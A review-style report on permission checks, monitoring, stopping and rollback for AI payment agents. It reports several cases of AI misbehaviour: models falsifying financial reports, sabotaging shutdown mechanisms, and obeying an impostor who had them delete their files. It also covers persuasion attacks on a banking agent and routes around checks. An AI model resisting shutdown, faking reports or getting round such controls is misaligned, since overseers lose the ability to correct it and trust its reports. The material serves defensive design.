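A EUR 5,000 limit on single payments would allow two payments of EUR 4,250 each. To block the second, the check has to keep track of the first. In Saha's protocol, the check reserves part of a budget whenever it permits an action. If the company sets a daily budget of EUR 5,000, the first payment leaves EUR 750, so the check refuses the second. The check must test the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or two requests arriving together could both pass.

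Because permits reserve money, an agent that keeps requesting them and never uses them can tie up the whole budget, and legitimate payments then fail for no visible reason. Saha addresses this by putting a deadline on permits. If the deadline passes with no report of what happened, the check releases the money and records the release.

Uchibeke's sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but version 1.0 of the system checks each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges that many small transfers could together exceed a limit and plans to track running totals in the next version.

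### Checking again at the last moment

Permission can lapse between the decision and the payment, so Das has the gateway test the authority again immediately before it acts. Each authority carries the version numbers of the rules in force when the check issued it. If anyone has since changed the rules or withdrawn the permission, the numbers no longer match and the payment fails. Saha requires the check to evaluate an action again after a person approves it, so a manager's approval does not override a budget that has since run out.

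The gateway might crash after sending the order but before recording the bank's reply. When it restarts, it has no record of whether the supplier was paid, and sending the order again might pay the supplier twice. Saha forbids a second attempt unless the program can establish that the first had no effect. Otherwise, the program must record the outcome as unknown and leave the matter to the bank or a person. The program can reduce the risk by attaching a reference number derived from the permit, which lets a bank that supports such numbers recognize a duplicate. A permission check alone can't ensure that a payment happens exactly once, because the payment happens at the bank.

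### A public contest

The largest test of a permission check in these works comes from Uchibeke, who has a stake in the result as the founder of APort Technologies, which develops and operates the system tested. APort put an AI banking agent online and invited the public to persuade it to make unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the hardest of five levels. By March 2026, participants had held 1,151 sessions and the check had made 4,437 decisions, including 2,419 denials.

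| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Any recipient, high limits | Very strict (described in two different ways) |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6 percent) | 0 |

At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The other 586 attempts reached the check, which allowed 581 because its rules permitted almost anything. The check worked as designed, so the contest mainly compares loose rules with strict ones.

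The significance of the zero depends on what the strict rules allowed. Uchibeke says in one passage that the hardest level had "zero capabilities, $0 limit", but in another that the rules allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits. If the first description is right, no transfer could have succeeded however persuasive the participant was, so the result was almost guaranteed. Uchibeke also doesn't report how many legitimate payments the strict rules would have blocked, which matters because a check that denies everything is of little use to a company that needs to pay suppliers.

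The contest does support the narrower claim that a check can block a transfer even after the model has been persuaded to request it. In multiple sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the check denied the model's request because the amount or the recipient broke a rule. Uchibeke acknowledges that participants chose their own levels, could not see the rules and mostly relied on persuasion, so the results may not carry over to skilled technical attackers.

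### A privileged program misused for someone else

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to use its authority on their behalf. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account could easily become one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its particular values, is permitted.

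Suppose a developer gives an agent a refund tool, and a fraudulent email causes the model to enter a thief's account number. The toolkit may check that the number has the right format before it runs the call. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe may apply others on its servers, which the audit did not cover.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a permission check, ScopeGate, and ran the same fraudulent request with and without it. Without it, LangChain on its default settings changed the payout account to the attacker's. ScopeGate denied the change because the account wasn't on the approved list. None of 48 prepared tricks, such as look-alike letters and misspelled tool names, got past it. Mellafe Zuvic then gave an AI attacker 40 tries and told it the reason for each denial. The attacker made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate denied them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all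 ten legitimate requests. These samples are small, the payments were simulated, and Mellafe Zuvic designed both the tool and the tests.

### Wrong rules and false facts

An early version of ScopeGate denied a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. This rule failed when the amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so the payment passed. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake in testing and changed the rule to allow a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit.

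Mistakes can also block payments that should pass. Saha's draft requires programs to write sums of money as text, such as "40.00", to avoid rounding errors. The reference implementation rejected sums in that form, including the draft's own example, when it tested them against a numeric limit.

Even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if it is given false facts. Each request in Saha's protocol includes a reason for the action, usually written by the AI model. An agent could write that the finance manager had approved a payment by phone. Saha therefore keeps the stated reason for the record but bars the check from using it, because "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words". Mellafe Zuvic applies the same principle to the rules themselves and allows nothing in them to come from a model's output, even indirectly. If an agent updates the list of approved suppliers from incoming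 invoices, a fraudster can use one invoice to get an account onto the list and a second to collect the money.

Text can't change the authorization function, but it can change the values and context that the function receives. This qualifies Bhattarai and Vu's claim that persuasive text cannot influence the function.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Running totals catch a series of small payments, but other harmful sequences have no total to track. Das describes an agent with permission to search that hands part of its task to a second agent, which runs commands on the computer. Neither agent exceeds its own permissions, but together they do something that nobody authorized. Das would require separate permission for the handover and limit how many times agents can pass a task along. Uchibeke's system has no rules for handovers yet.

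Another remedy is to track where information came from. Bhattarai and Vu attach labels such as "confidential" to data, and the check denies any email containing confidential material unless someone has first declassified it. An agent could then be allowed to read a password file and to send email, but not to email the password. The labels work less well when a model rewrites the material in its own words, and Bhattarai and Vu do not claim to clean free-form text perfectly. Their system enforces only the rules people have written, and they also concede that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe.

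### Ways around the check

A check on the payment tool doesn't limit an agent that can also reach the bank through a web browser or a command line. Das requires every route the agent might use to get the same effect to either pass through a check or be unable to produce that effect. By that standard, a component the agent can skip doesn't count as the point of enforcement. For a company, this mostly means giving the bank credentials only to the gateway.

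It can be hard to tell whether a check blocks anything. Uchibeke lists a LangChain "callback", code that LangChain runs when a tool starts, among the places where the system enforces its decisions in production. Mellafe Zuvic inspected LangChain's code and concluded that a callback can observe a call but can't block it through its return value. Unless Uchibeke's integration blocks the call in some other way, a denial there would be logged but wouldn't stop the call. The reference implementation of Saha's protocol instead wraps each tool in its own code, and Saha reports testing it with a working agent.

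An outage can also let actions bypass the check. Saha recommends that the program making payments do nothing if it can't reach the check. A company may instead let the program take a short list of harmless actions, or any action, though Saha forbids making the last option the default. Uchibeke's system also denies by default during an outage, but operators can change this while they develop or migrate their software. If a company forgets to change it back, an attacker could bypass the check by disconnecting it.

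### When approvers stop reading

NIST's warning about "consent fatigue" applies to the finance manager too. If an agent sends the manager 400 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, reading them all takes three hours and twenty minutes, while clicking "approve" on all of them takes a few minutes. Tying each approval to one exact action doesn't help if the manager no longer reads the requests.

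None of these experiments measured how carefully people approve requests. Uchibeke has specified the "escalate" decision but not yet implemented it, ScopeGate can only allow or deny, and DelegationBench automatically answered yes to the models' questions. The case for human approval at the top tier therefore depends on the assumption that the approver reads the request, which nobody has tested in these designs.

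An attacker may also exploit fatigue. Saha points out that an agent could flood an approver with requests, and proposes limiting how many it can send and how long they stay open. Saha also requires the check to reject any rule-breaking proposal before it reaches a person, so the manager never has to consider a payment the company could not make.

The number of requests also depends on who decides when to ask. In Pochampally's benchmark, the models held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where the students would have gone ahead, so an agent that follows its own judgment may make many needless requests. A narrow standing permission, such as one for small payments to known suppliers, reduces the number of requests without relying on the agent's judgment.

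The wording of a permission request also affects whether the model acts after the user says yes. Pochampally continued 227 tasks in which a model had stopped to ask something, replying "Yes, go ahead with that action" each time. The model then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 65 percent of those where it had offered an alternative, probably because a plain yes leaves it unclear which option the user wants. A form that shows one exact action, with buttons to approve or refuse it, avoids this ambiguity. The check should fill in the form directly from the proposed payment, because if the agent writes the summary, the manager may read "EUR 850" and approve a payment of EUR 8,500.

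## How detection followed by interruption works

If a finance manager misreads EUR 8,500 as EUR 850 and approves the payment, it passes the permission check. The company then depends on somebody noticing the mistake.

The company also depends on people noticing problems that no rule covers, because a permission check can only apply rules that somebody has already written. Suppose a fault in the packaging supplier's billing software sends out the same EUR 850 invoice every working day, each time with a new invoice number. Every payment is below the limit and goes to a familiar account, so the check allows it. After two weeks, a warehouse clerk points out that the company has paid for ten deliveries and received one. No rule mentions deliveries, but an analyst can still pause the agent that afternoon.

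How much this helps depends on what the monitor can detect and what the analyst is allowed to do. A monitor that checks only for new accounts and large sums would have missed the duplicate invoices too. An analyst who is allowed to stop the agent only for reasons on a fixed list might have had to let the payments continue.

### Eight steps from signal to restart

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
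|---|---|---|
| Signal | The agent's payment orders and the company's payment history | A score for how unusual each order is |
| Alarm threshold | The score | An alert, or nothing |
| Decision | The alert and whatever the analyst can find out | A choice to stop the agent or let it continue |
| Authority | The analyst's choice | A command from someone entitled to give it |
| Delivery | The command | A halt at the agent, the payment gateway or both |
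| Safe state | A halted agent with work in progress | A condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm |
| Reversal | A list of what the agent did | Restored records, returned money, or a loss the company accepts |
| Restart | The cause of the problem and evidence of a repair | A working agent, perhaps with narrower permissions |

Each step needs the one before it, so an excellent monitor prevents nothing if nobody with authority reads its alerts.

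### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents

Perez distinguishes four "paradigms of interruption". The simplest is the escalator, where anyone can see the danger and is allowed to press the stop button. Pressing it is usually safe, but people still fail to do it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

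Stopping a chemical plant can cause an accident, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment may release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and automatic systems back them up in case they fail.

Stopping a train endangers the one behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the nearest signal box, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, much as a missing answer to a permission check counts as a refusal under default deny.

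AI agents combine these difficulties. Their activity is spread across models, tools, cloud services and several companies, so a stop may have to follow a safe order and reach many places at once. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike the older machines, may work out how the stop operates and act to defeat it.

### Signals and alarms

A monitor can miss an agent's gradual drift away from its task because each step seems reasonable on its own. Such drift is sometimes easy to detect. In an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Whether that is enough warning depends on how fast the agent takes those steps.

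An agent can also corrupt the data that detection relies on. In tests that Perez describes, AI models playing financial agents under threat of dismissal falsified profit reports and overwrote the original data. A company should therefore take its payment data from the bank rather than from the agent's report of what it paid.

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more problems but also creates more false alarms to review. In the earlier hypothetical, a monitor flagged 80 of 100 forbidden payments along with 198 permitted ones. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, and the monitor flags 95 forbidden payments and 990 permitted ones. At two minutes per alert, catching the 15 additional forbidden payments raises the analyst's work from about nine hours to about 36, and the analyst may read each alert less carefully.

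People can also misread an alarm that works correctly. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. According to Perez, the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Deciding to stop, and being entitled to

Someone who understands an alarm may still not act on it, even with the means and the duty to stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation figures showing that they do so in only about 3 percent of cases.

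The person who sees the danger often has no power to stop it. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. California addressed the same problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A company could similarly let its warehouse clerk ask for a pause and have the analyst decide within minutes.

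The rules for using a stop must also cover dangers nobody listed in advance. London's railway byelaws prohibit setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause" and punish misuse with a fine. This lets a passenger react to an unforeseen hazard while discouraging pranks. A company that wants its analyst to catch unforeseen problems needs a similarly broad standard and must accept some mistaken stops.

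A stop command can also come from an impostor. In one case that Perez reports, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. Perez therefore wants an independent mechanism to verify who sent a command and whether that person may give it. But an escalator's emergency stop button would be useless if it asked for a password, so for agents that control physical equipment, Perez also wants a manual control that anyone present can use without credentials.

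### The timing condition

A stop can prevent an action only if it arrives before the point of effect:

detection time + decision time + delivery time < time to the point of effect

Suppose the bank lets the company withdraw a payment order on its own until the transfer is final, which makes finality the point of effect. The monitor takes 3 seconds to raise an alert, the analyst takes 40 seconds to decide, and the withdrawal takes 5 seconds to reach the bank, for a total of 48 seconds. The withdrawal arrives 38 seconds too late if the agent uses an instant transfer that becomes final in 10 seconds, but hours early if the bank settles the payment overnight.

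The overnight payment is protected only if an analyst is at work to stop it before it settles. If the agent sends the order at 6 p.m. and the bank settles it at 2 a.m., an analyst who opens the alert at 8 a.m. is six hours late. The company should therefore test whether its slowest plausible response, not its average one, would come before settlement.

A late stop can still protect later payments. Suppose the agent sends an instant transfer every 15 seconds, and the first triggers the alert. By the time the stop takes effect at 48 seconds, the first three transfers are final. The company can still withdraw the fourth, because it left at 45 seconds, and the agent sends no more.

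Automating the decision would save the most time. If software decided in one second, the total would fall to 9 seconds, just fast enough to stop the instant transfer. But the software would act on every false alarm without anyone looking at the payment first.

The other option is to delay the effect. Perez suggests that the law could require a waiting period for certain actions, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the company holds every payment to a new account for an hour, a response time of 48 seconds is ample. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so the same response would have come too late unless the files had stayed recoverable. Waiting periods also delay legitimate actions, and Perez would limit them to cases where the possible harm justifies the wait.

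Under the Signal-Time-Authority framework, proposed by an independent researcher, oversight can control an action only if four things are in place before the action takes effect: a usable signal, enough time, the power to block or delay the action, and a policy that specifies what to do. A monitor that lacks any one of these may still help investigators later.

Requiring a policy is useful because an analyst with eight hours to act may still hesitate without instructions. But nobody can write a specific policy for a harm that nobody foresaw, so the company would need a general instruction, such as pausing the agent whenever its payments stop making sense. The paper proposing the framework tests it only in synthetic simulations and doesn't claim that they validate it for real systems.

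### Graded stops

A stop need not end everything the agent is doing. The company could choose among several responses:

- Throttle: the agent may make only one payment an hour, which gives the analyst time to look at each.
- Pause: the agent starts nothing new but keeps its memory and unfinished work.
- Withdraw credentials: the agent may keep planning and requesting payments, but the bank no longer accepts its orders.
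- Isolate: the agent loses its network connections, and investigators can examine it while it runs.
- Terminate: the agent's program ends, possibly along with information that would have explained the problem.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges such responses as a "containment ladder", running from limiting the rate of tool calls to an irreversible kill switch. An analyst can use a mild response on weak evidence, because wrongly slowing an agent does less harm than wrongly terminating it. For the duplicate invoices, pausing payments to one supplier would have been enough.

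*Simulating Action-Bound AI Safety*, a toy benchmark by the researcher behind Signal-Time-Authority, compares strict gates with milder limits on an agent's authority. The strict gates reduced unsafe actions but also stopped many harmless ones. Throttling kept most of that reduction with far fewer unnecessary hard stops. The result depends on the author's assumptions about how often alarms are false and how much harm a throttled agent can still do. Throttling wouldn't help against an agent that can delete a database with one command.

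### Who has to build the stop

Interruptibility is one of ten principles in a report on managing AI agents that accompanied the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Interruptibility means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

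The companion report divides the work among several parties. Developers should build stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, make it possible to redirect an agent without ending the whole task, and offer responses ranging from throttling to termination. Deployers, the organizations that put the agent to use, should decide how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, has to reverse the agent's effects there when necessary.

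For the payment agent, the developer would supply the pause function, and the company would choose the alarm threshold. A cloud provider might restore files the agent had changed. But none of them can take EUR 8,500 back from the supplier's bank account, so they cannot fulfill the promise to reverse actions "at any point".

An agent may resist being stopped, which is a good reason to keep the stop outside its reasoning. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model, made most of the models more likely to resist. These dilemmas were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic and harmless scenarios,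 the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 percent.

Even a model that resists depends on other software to run its tool calls. Perez concludes that people can stop that software whatever the model writes, for example by closing an account or cutting a connection.

### Why one stop may not reach everything

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent. None of them halts everything:

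| Where the stop acts | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions that the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The agent's connections to tools | Attempts to retry or use a different tool | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | A copy that starts on another server | Deployer or cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
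| The processors | Chips already in use, because export controls cover their acquisition and not their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Effects on outside systems, while the logs may be lost | Utility or data center |

Suppose the analyst persuades the model provider to cut off the payment agent's access to its model. The agent's program may still hold three approved payments in a queue and send them at midnight. If the analyst closes the payment gateway instead, the agent might try to reach the bank through a web browser. A sensible order would be to withdraw the bank credentials, empty the queue, save the logs and then end the program. Cutting the power first could destroy the record of which payments had already gone out.

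The July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another place, which Perez notes is not among his six. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components. Stopping one of them would not have stopped the others, which might already have received its messages.

The incident also shows how control can be divided between companies. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents' access but could not shut them down.

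Companies that each control part of a system may have no duty to help one another. When the Conficker computer worm spread from 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". For AI agents, Perez proposes a plan, made before deployment, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop an agent.

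A stop command may appear to have failed even when the system has received it. On the London Underground, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't automatically brake the train. The driver may carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little response, and about thirteen climbed down onto the track. An analyst who clicks "stop" and sees nothing happen may also try something drastic, so the software should confirm that it has received the command and report which parts of the agent are still running.

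### When a halted system is still dangerous

In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Neither stopping the train nor switching off its engine had put it in a safe state.

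Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave similar dangers. Suppose an agent is paying 500 employees and an analyst terminates it after the 200th payment. The other 300 employees go unpaid, and if the agent restarts from the beginning, it will pay the first 200 twice. Letting it finish might have been safer, but that depends on what was wrong. If the agent had been sending wages to a thief's account, every further payment would have added to the loss.

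The company therefore has to define a safe state for each task before anything goes wrong. The EU AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, doesn't define the term. For the payment agent, a safe state might mean that no orders are waiting, no supplier record is half changed, and a person has taken over any urgent payments.

### Undoing what the agent did

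Halting an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the changes it has made to the outside world. Operators can always roll back the internal state by deleting part of the agent's context, but they can reverse only some of the external changes. Rolling back the internal state alone may make matters worse, because an agent with no memory of paying an invoice may pay it again.

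Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

1. Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
2. The person or agent responsible can put it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. The EUR 8,500 payment fails the second requirement because the company needs the bank or the supplier to return the money, and the third because the supplier has received it. An email that discloses employees' salaries permanently fails the third requirement because deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget the salaries.

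Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 software tools that agents can use on a five-level scale, where higher levels mean the effects are harder to recover from. They placed 203 tools above the lowest level, including 115 at the highest, which includes disclosure to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one of them reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was higher for 67. Most of the disagreements therefore suggest that the draft ratings overstated how recoverable the effects are.

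A perfect restoration can also destroy other people's work. Suppose the agent damages a supplier file at 9 a.m., a colleague adds a new contact at 10, and the company restores the 8 a.m. copy at 11. The restoration removes both the agent's damage and the new contact. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edits. A more careful procedure merged the versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

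If the company can't restore things exactly as they were, it may be able to compensate. If the agent paid EUR 8,500 on an invoice for EUR 850, the supplier can return EUR 7,650. This works well if the supplier cooperates and the company didn't need the money in the meantime. If the company paid its staff late because the money was missing, the refund doesn't repair that harm. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function doesn't show that the remaining consequences are small.

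Some systems prepare compensating steps in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes how designers have adapted the "saga", a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long transaction with one that offsets it. If an agent orders packaging, books a truck and then fails to pay, the system cancels the truck and then the order. SagaLLM generates these offsetting steps when it plans the work. STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. But canceling an order is itself an action with outside effects, so it can fail or cost money, and it may need permission.

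Few agents have such arrangements. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and finds that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. A system can't repair the consequences of a bad record unless it noted, when it acted, which decisions relied on that record. Without those notes, a company that discovers in November that its supplier list has been corrupt since June would have to search every payment by hand.

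### Conditions for restarting

Aviation regulators require a repair before a grounded aircraft returns to service. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The work also included new software and pilot training. Perez points out that the aircraft's return depended on evidence that the danger was gone, not on finishing the accident investigation.

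In a similar case in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users after a US government order restricted foreign access to them. It restored access in stages, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. No law required this procedure, and Perez found no AI governance instrument that specifies who may authorize a restart or on what evidence.

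Restarting the agent can repeat the original problem. If a fraudulent invoice planted a false account number in the agent's memory, the agent may use it again as soon as it has its credentials back, so the company has to remove the false record before the restart. Payments that were waiting when the agent stopped also need a new permission check, because somebody may have paid the supplier by hand in the meantime.

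The fix for the duplicate invoices is a new rule that lets the agent pay for packaging only when the warehouse has recorded a matching delivery. If the supplier's software fails again, the permission check will hold the second invoice the morning it arrives.

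## Designs that combine checking and stopping

Instead of writing a rule about deliveries, the company could have dealt with the duplicate invoices by installing a detector that holds back any invoice resembling one paid the day before. Such a detector, called a blocking monitor, shares features with both authorization and intervention, so it tests the claim that the two differ in kind.

### Timing and basis

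Mechanisms differ in whether they act before or after an action takes effect, and in whether they act because permission is missing or because something looks harmful. The debate conflates these two distinctions, which together give four kinds of mechanism. In each cell below, the agent is trying to pay EUR 8,500 into a new account, or has already done so, without the finance manager's approval.

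| | Acts on whether a rule or person permits the payment | Acts on whether the payment looks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before the point of effect | Permission check: the gateway finds no approval on file and holds the order. | Blocking monitor: a detector notices the new account and the large sum, and holds the order. |
| After the point of effect | Revocation or audit against the rule: that night, an auditor compares the bank statement with the approvals, finds none for this payment, and the company withdraws the agent's permission to pay. | Detection and stop: an alert goes off, and an analyst stops the agent after the bank has received the order. |

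People who treat the mechanisms as sharply distinct usually compare a permission check with a system that detects and stops actions already under way. These differ both in when they intervene and in whether actions need permission, so it's easy to credit one difference with the effects of the other. For example, stopping an action before it runs is not an advantage specific to requiring permission, because a blocking monitor can do it too.

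The methods in different columns catch different payments. An audit against the rule would find an unapproved payment to a familiar supplier, which a detector might miss, while a detector might flag a payment to a fraudster's account even though the manager had approved it. Whether the company still has its money when a payment is caught depends on the row.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

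In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program just before it breaks the policy. This class of monitors includes firewalls and the reference monitors on which permission checks are modelled. In Schneider's theory, the same kind of monitor therefore both checks permission and halts the program.

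Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Here σ and τ stand for runs of the program, and P(σ) means that run σ obeys the policy.

1. The policy judges each run on its own. A ban on leaking information fails this condition, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can redeem a violation. If a partial run τ breaks the policy, so does every run that begins with τ: not P(τ) implies not P(τσ), for every σ.
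3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If σ breaks the policy, then for some number i, the first i steps of σ already break it.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they state that some identifiable bad thing never happens. The EUR 5,000 rule is a safety property, but a promise that every supplier will eventually get paid is not, because the agent has never definitely broken it at any given moment. In Schneider's example of a seller who has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivery but can't make the seller deliver.

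The second condition limits what a late stop can do. Once an unapproved payment has gone out, the agent has broken the rule, even if an analyst stops the agent a second later and the supplier returns the money. The stop may still prevent another breach.

A company might prefer a more forgiving rule under which a manager must approve every large payment within three days of its being made. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block logins while it watches the clock. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes, because the deadline still passes if it halts the program. Likewise, the company can detect a breach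 of the three-day approval rule, but no monitor can prevent one by halting the agent.

The way a company connects its systems determines whether a monitor can prevent a payment or only observe it. If the agent holds the bank credentials, the monitor can only observe its orders, but the same monitor applying the same test can block them if every order passes through a gateway.

Basin and colleagues also point out that a program can request permission for an action from a halting monitor, which replies "permit" or "deny", much as the decision component does in a standard access-control system. This is the best formal support for treating authorization and intervention as one mechanism. However, it only covers monitors that act before an action takes effect, and the theory, by design, doesn't specify where a policy comes from. The policy P could encode the finance manager's approvals or a list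 of suspicious patterns, and the proofs would be the same.

Schneider shows that two such monitors running in tandem enforce both their policies, so a company that adds a blocking monitor behind its permission check doesn't weaken the check. But the added monitor may block payments that the manager approved. A monitor that halts everything satisfies any safety policy, so Basin and colleagues also require a monitor to leave compliant runs alone.

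### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Halting a program is a crude response. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert one that the program didn't request. They proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that these monitors are strictly more powerful than monitors that can only halt.

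Suppose the company requires every packaging order to be part of a complete purchase, with a truck booked and the expense recorded. An order on its own breaks this policy, so a halting monitor would have to refuse the first step of every purchase. An edit automaton can instead hold back the order and the truck booking while making it appear to the agent that both went through. It releases all three actions once the agent records the expense, which completes the purchase. If the agent never gets that far, neither the order nor the booking is sent.

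Ligatti and colleagues call the policies that monitors can enforce in this way infinite renewal properties. Under such a policy, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. The agent may leave a purchase incomplete for a while, as long as it keeps returning to a point where the run so far is valid. These properties include every safety property and some policies that are not safety properties.

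The pretence fails when the agent needs a real reply from outside. A monitor can't hold back an email, wait for the agent to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Likewise, if the agent can't continue until the trucking firm confirms a time, the monitor has to let the booking go out first. Edit automata can do more than allow or halt actions, but only by holding an action before its point of effect.

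### Permission that can end during use

Traditional access control checks a request only once, before granting access. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed checking during use as well. Their model tests three kinds of requirement: authorizations, which depend on the attributes of the user and the object; obligations, which somebody has to fulfil; and conditions, which concern the environment. A system can evaluate each of them before or during use.

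The agent could be paying 40 small invoices over twenty minutes, under a permission that holds only while the company has at least EUR 50,000 in the bank. After the 25th payment, the balance falls to EUR 49,000, so the system withdraws the permission and interrupts the agent, leaving 15 invoices unpaid. Because the system interrupted the agent over its lapsed permission, the interruption shows that the agent had permission for the first 25 payments and lacked it for the rest, even though it looks like a stop to anyone watching.

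Slides by Sandhu mark decisions after use as "N/A". The system may still update its records at that stage, for instance by deducting a payment from a budget, but it can no longer allow or refuse the action. A later audit can still establish whether the agent had permission.

Revocation, which withdraws a permission already given, works only if something checks the permission again. If the company removes the agent from its list of approved payers, but nothing checks the list and the agent's bank password still works, the payments continue. The kill switch in the *Five Primitives* design avoids this problem because the permission check reads the switch before every action.

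Ending the agent's program works without a check, but it leaves the permission in place, so a restarted copy could keep making payments. A company with a misbehaving agent will usually want to both revoke the permission and end the program. The reason for revoking a permission can also differ from the reason for refusing a payment. An analyst may revoke the permission on suspicion alone, and the check then refuses the next payment because the agent no longer has permission, even if that payment looks innocent.

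### Interruption at seven points

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, goes furthest in merging the two mechanisms. Tallam, who writes from the AI company Kamiwaza, proposes a single component, the "reasoning plane", that makes every decision about an agent. Four existing layers of company security (network, identity, endpoint and data) then carry the decision out. The component can act at seven points and has six responses besides simply letting the agent continue. For the supplier payment, it might act like this:

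| Point | What the agent is doing | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | Planning to pay the invoice and email the supplier | Escalate: send the plan to the finance manager |
| Context retrieval | Searching for the invoice | Narrow: open only this supplier's files |
| Tool selection | Choosing the payment tool | Narrow: let the tool pay only this supplier |
| Argument generation | Filling in the sum and the account | Modify: replace the account number with a reference to the one on file |
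| Action commit | Sending the order | Defer until a check of the account is complete, or pause |
| Output return | Reading the bank's reply | Roll back: ask the bank to cancel |
| Audit emission | Finishing, while the system seals its record | Modify: correct the record before sealing it |

Tallam argues that ordinary allow-or-deny systems are a special case of this design. If the component acts only at the fifth point, and can only allow an action or pause it forever, it is indistinguishable from a traditional permission check.

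This is true almost by construction, except that a pause that never ends is not quite the same as a refusal. An agent that receives a refusal can look for another route, while a paused agent waits.

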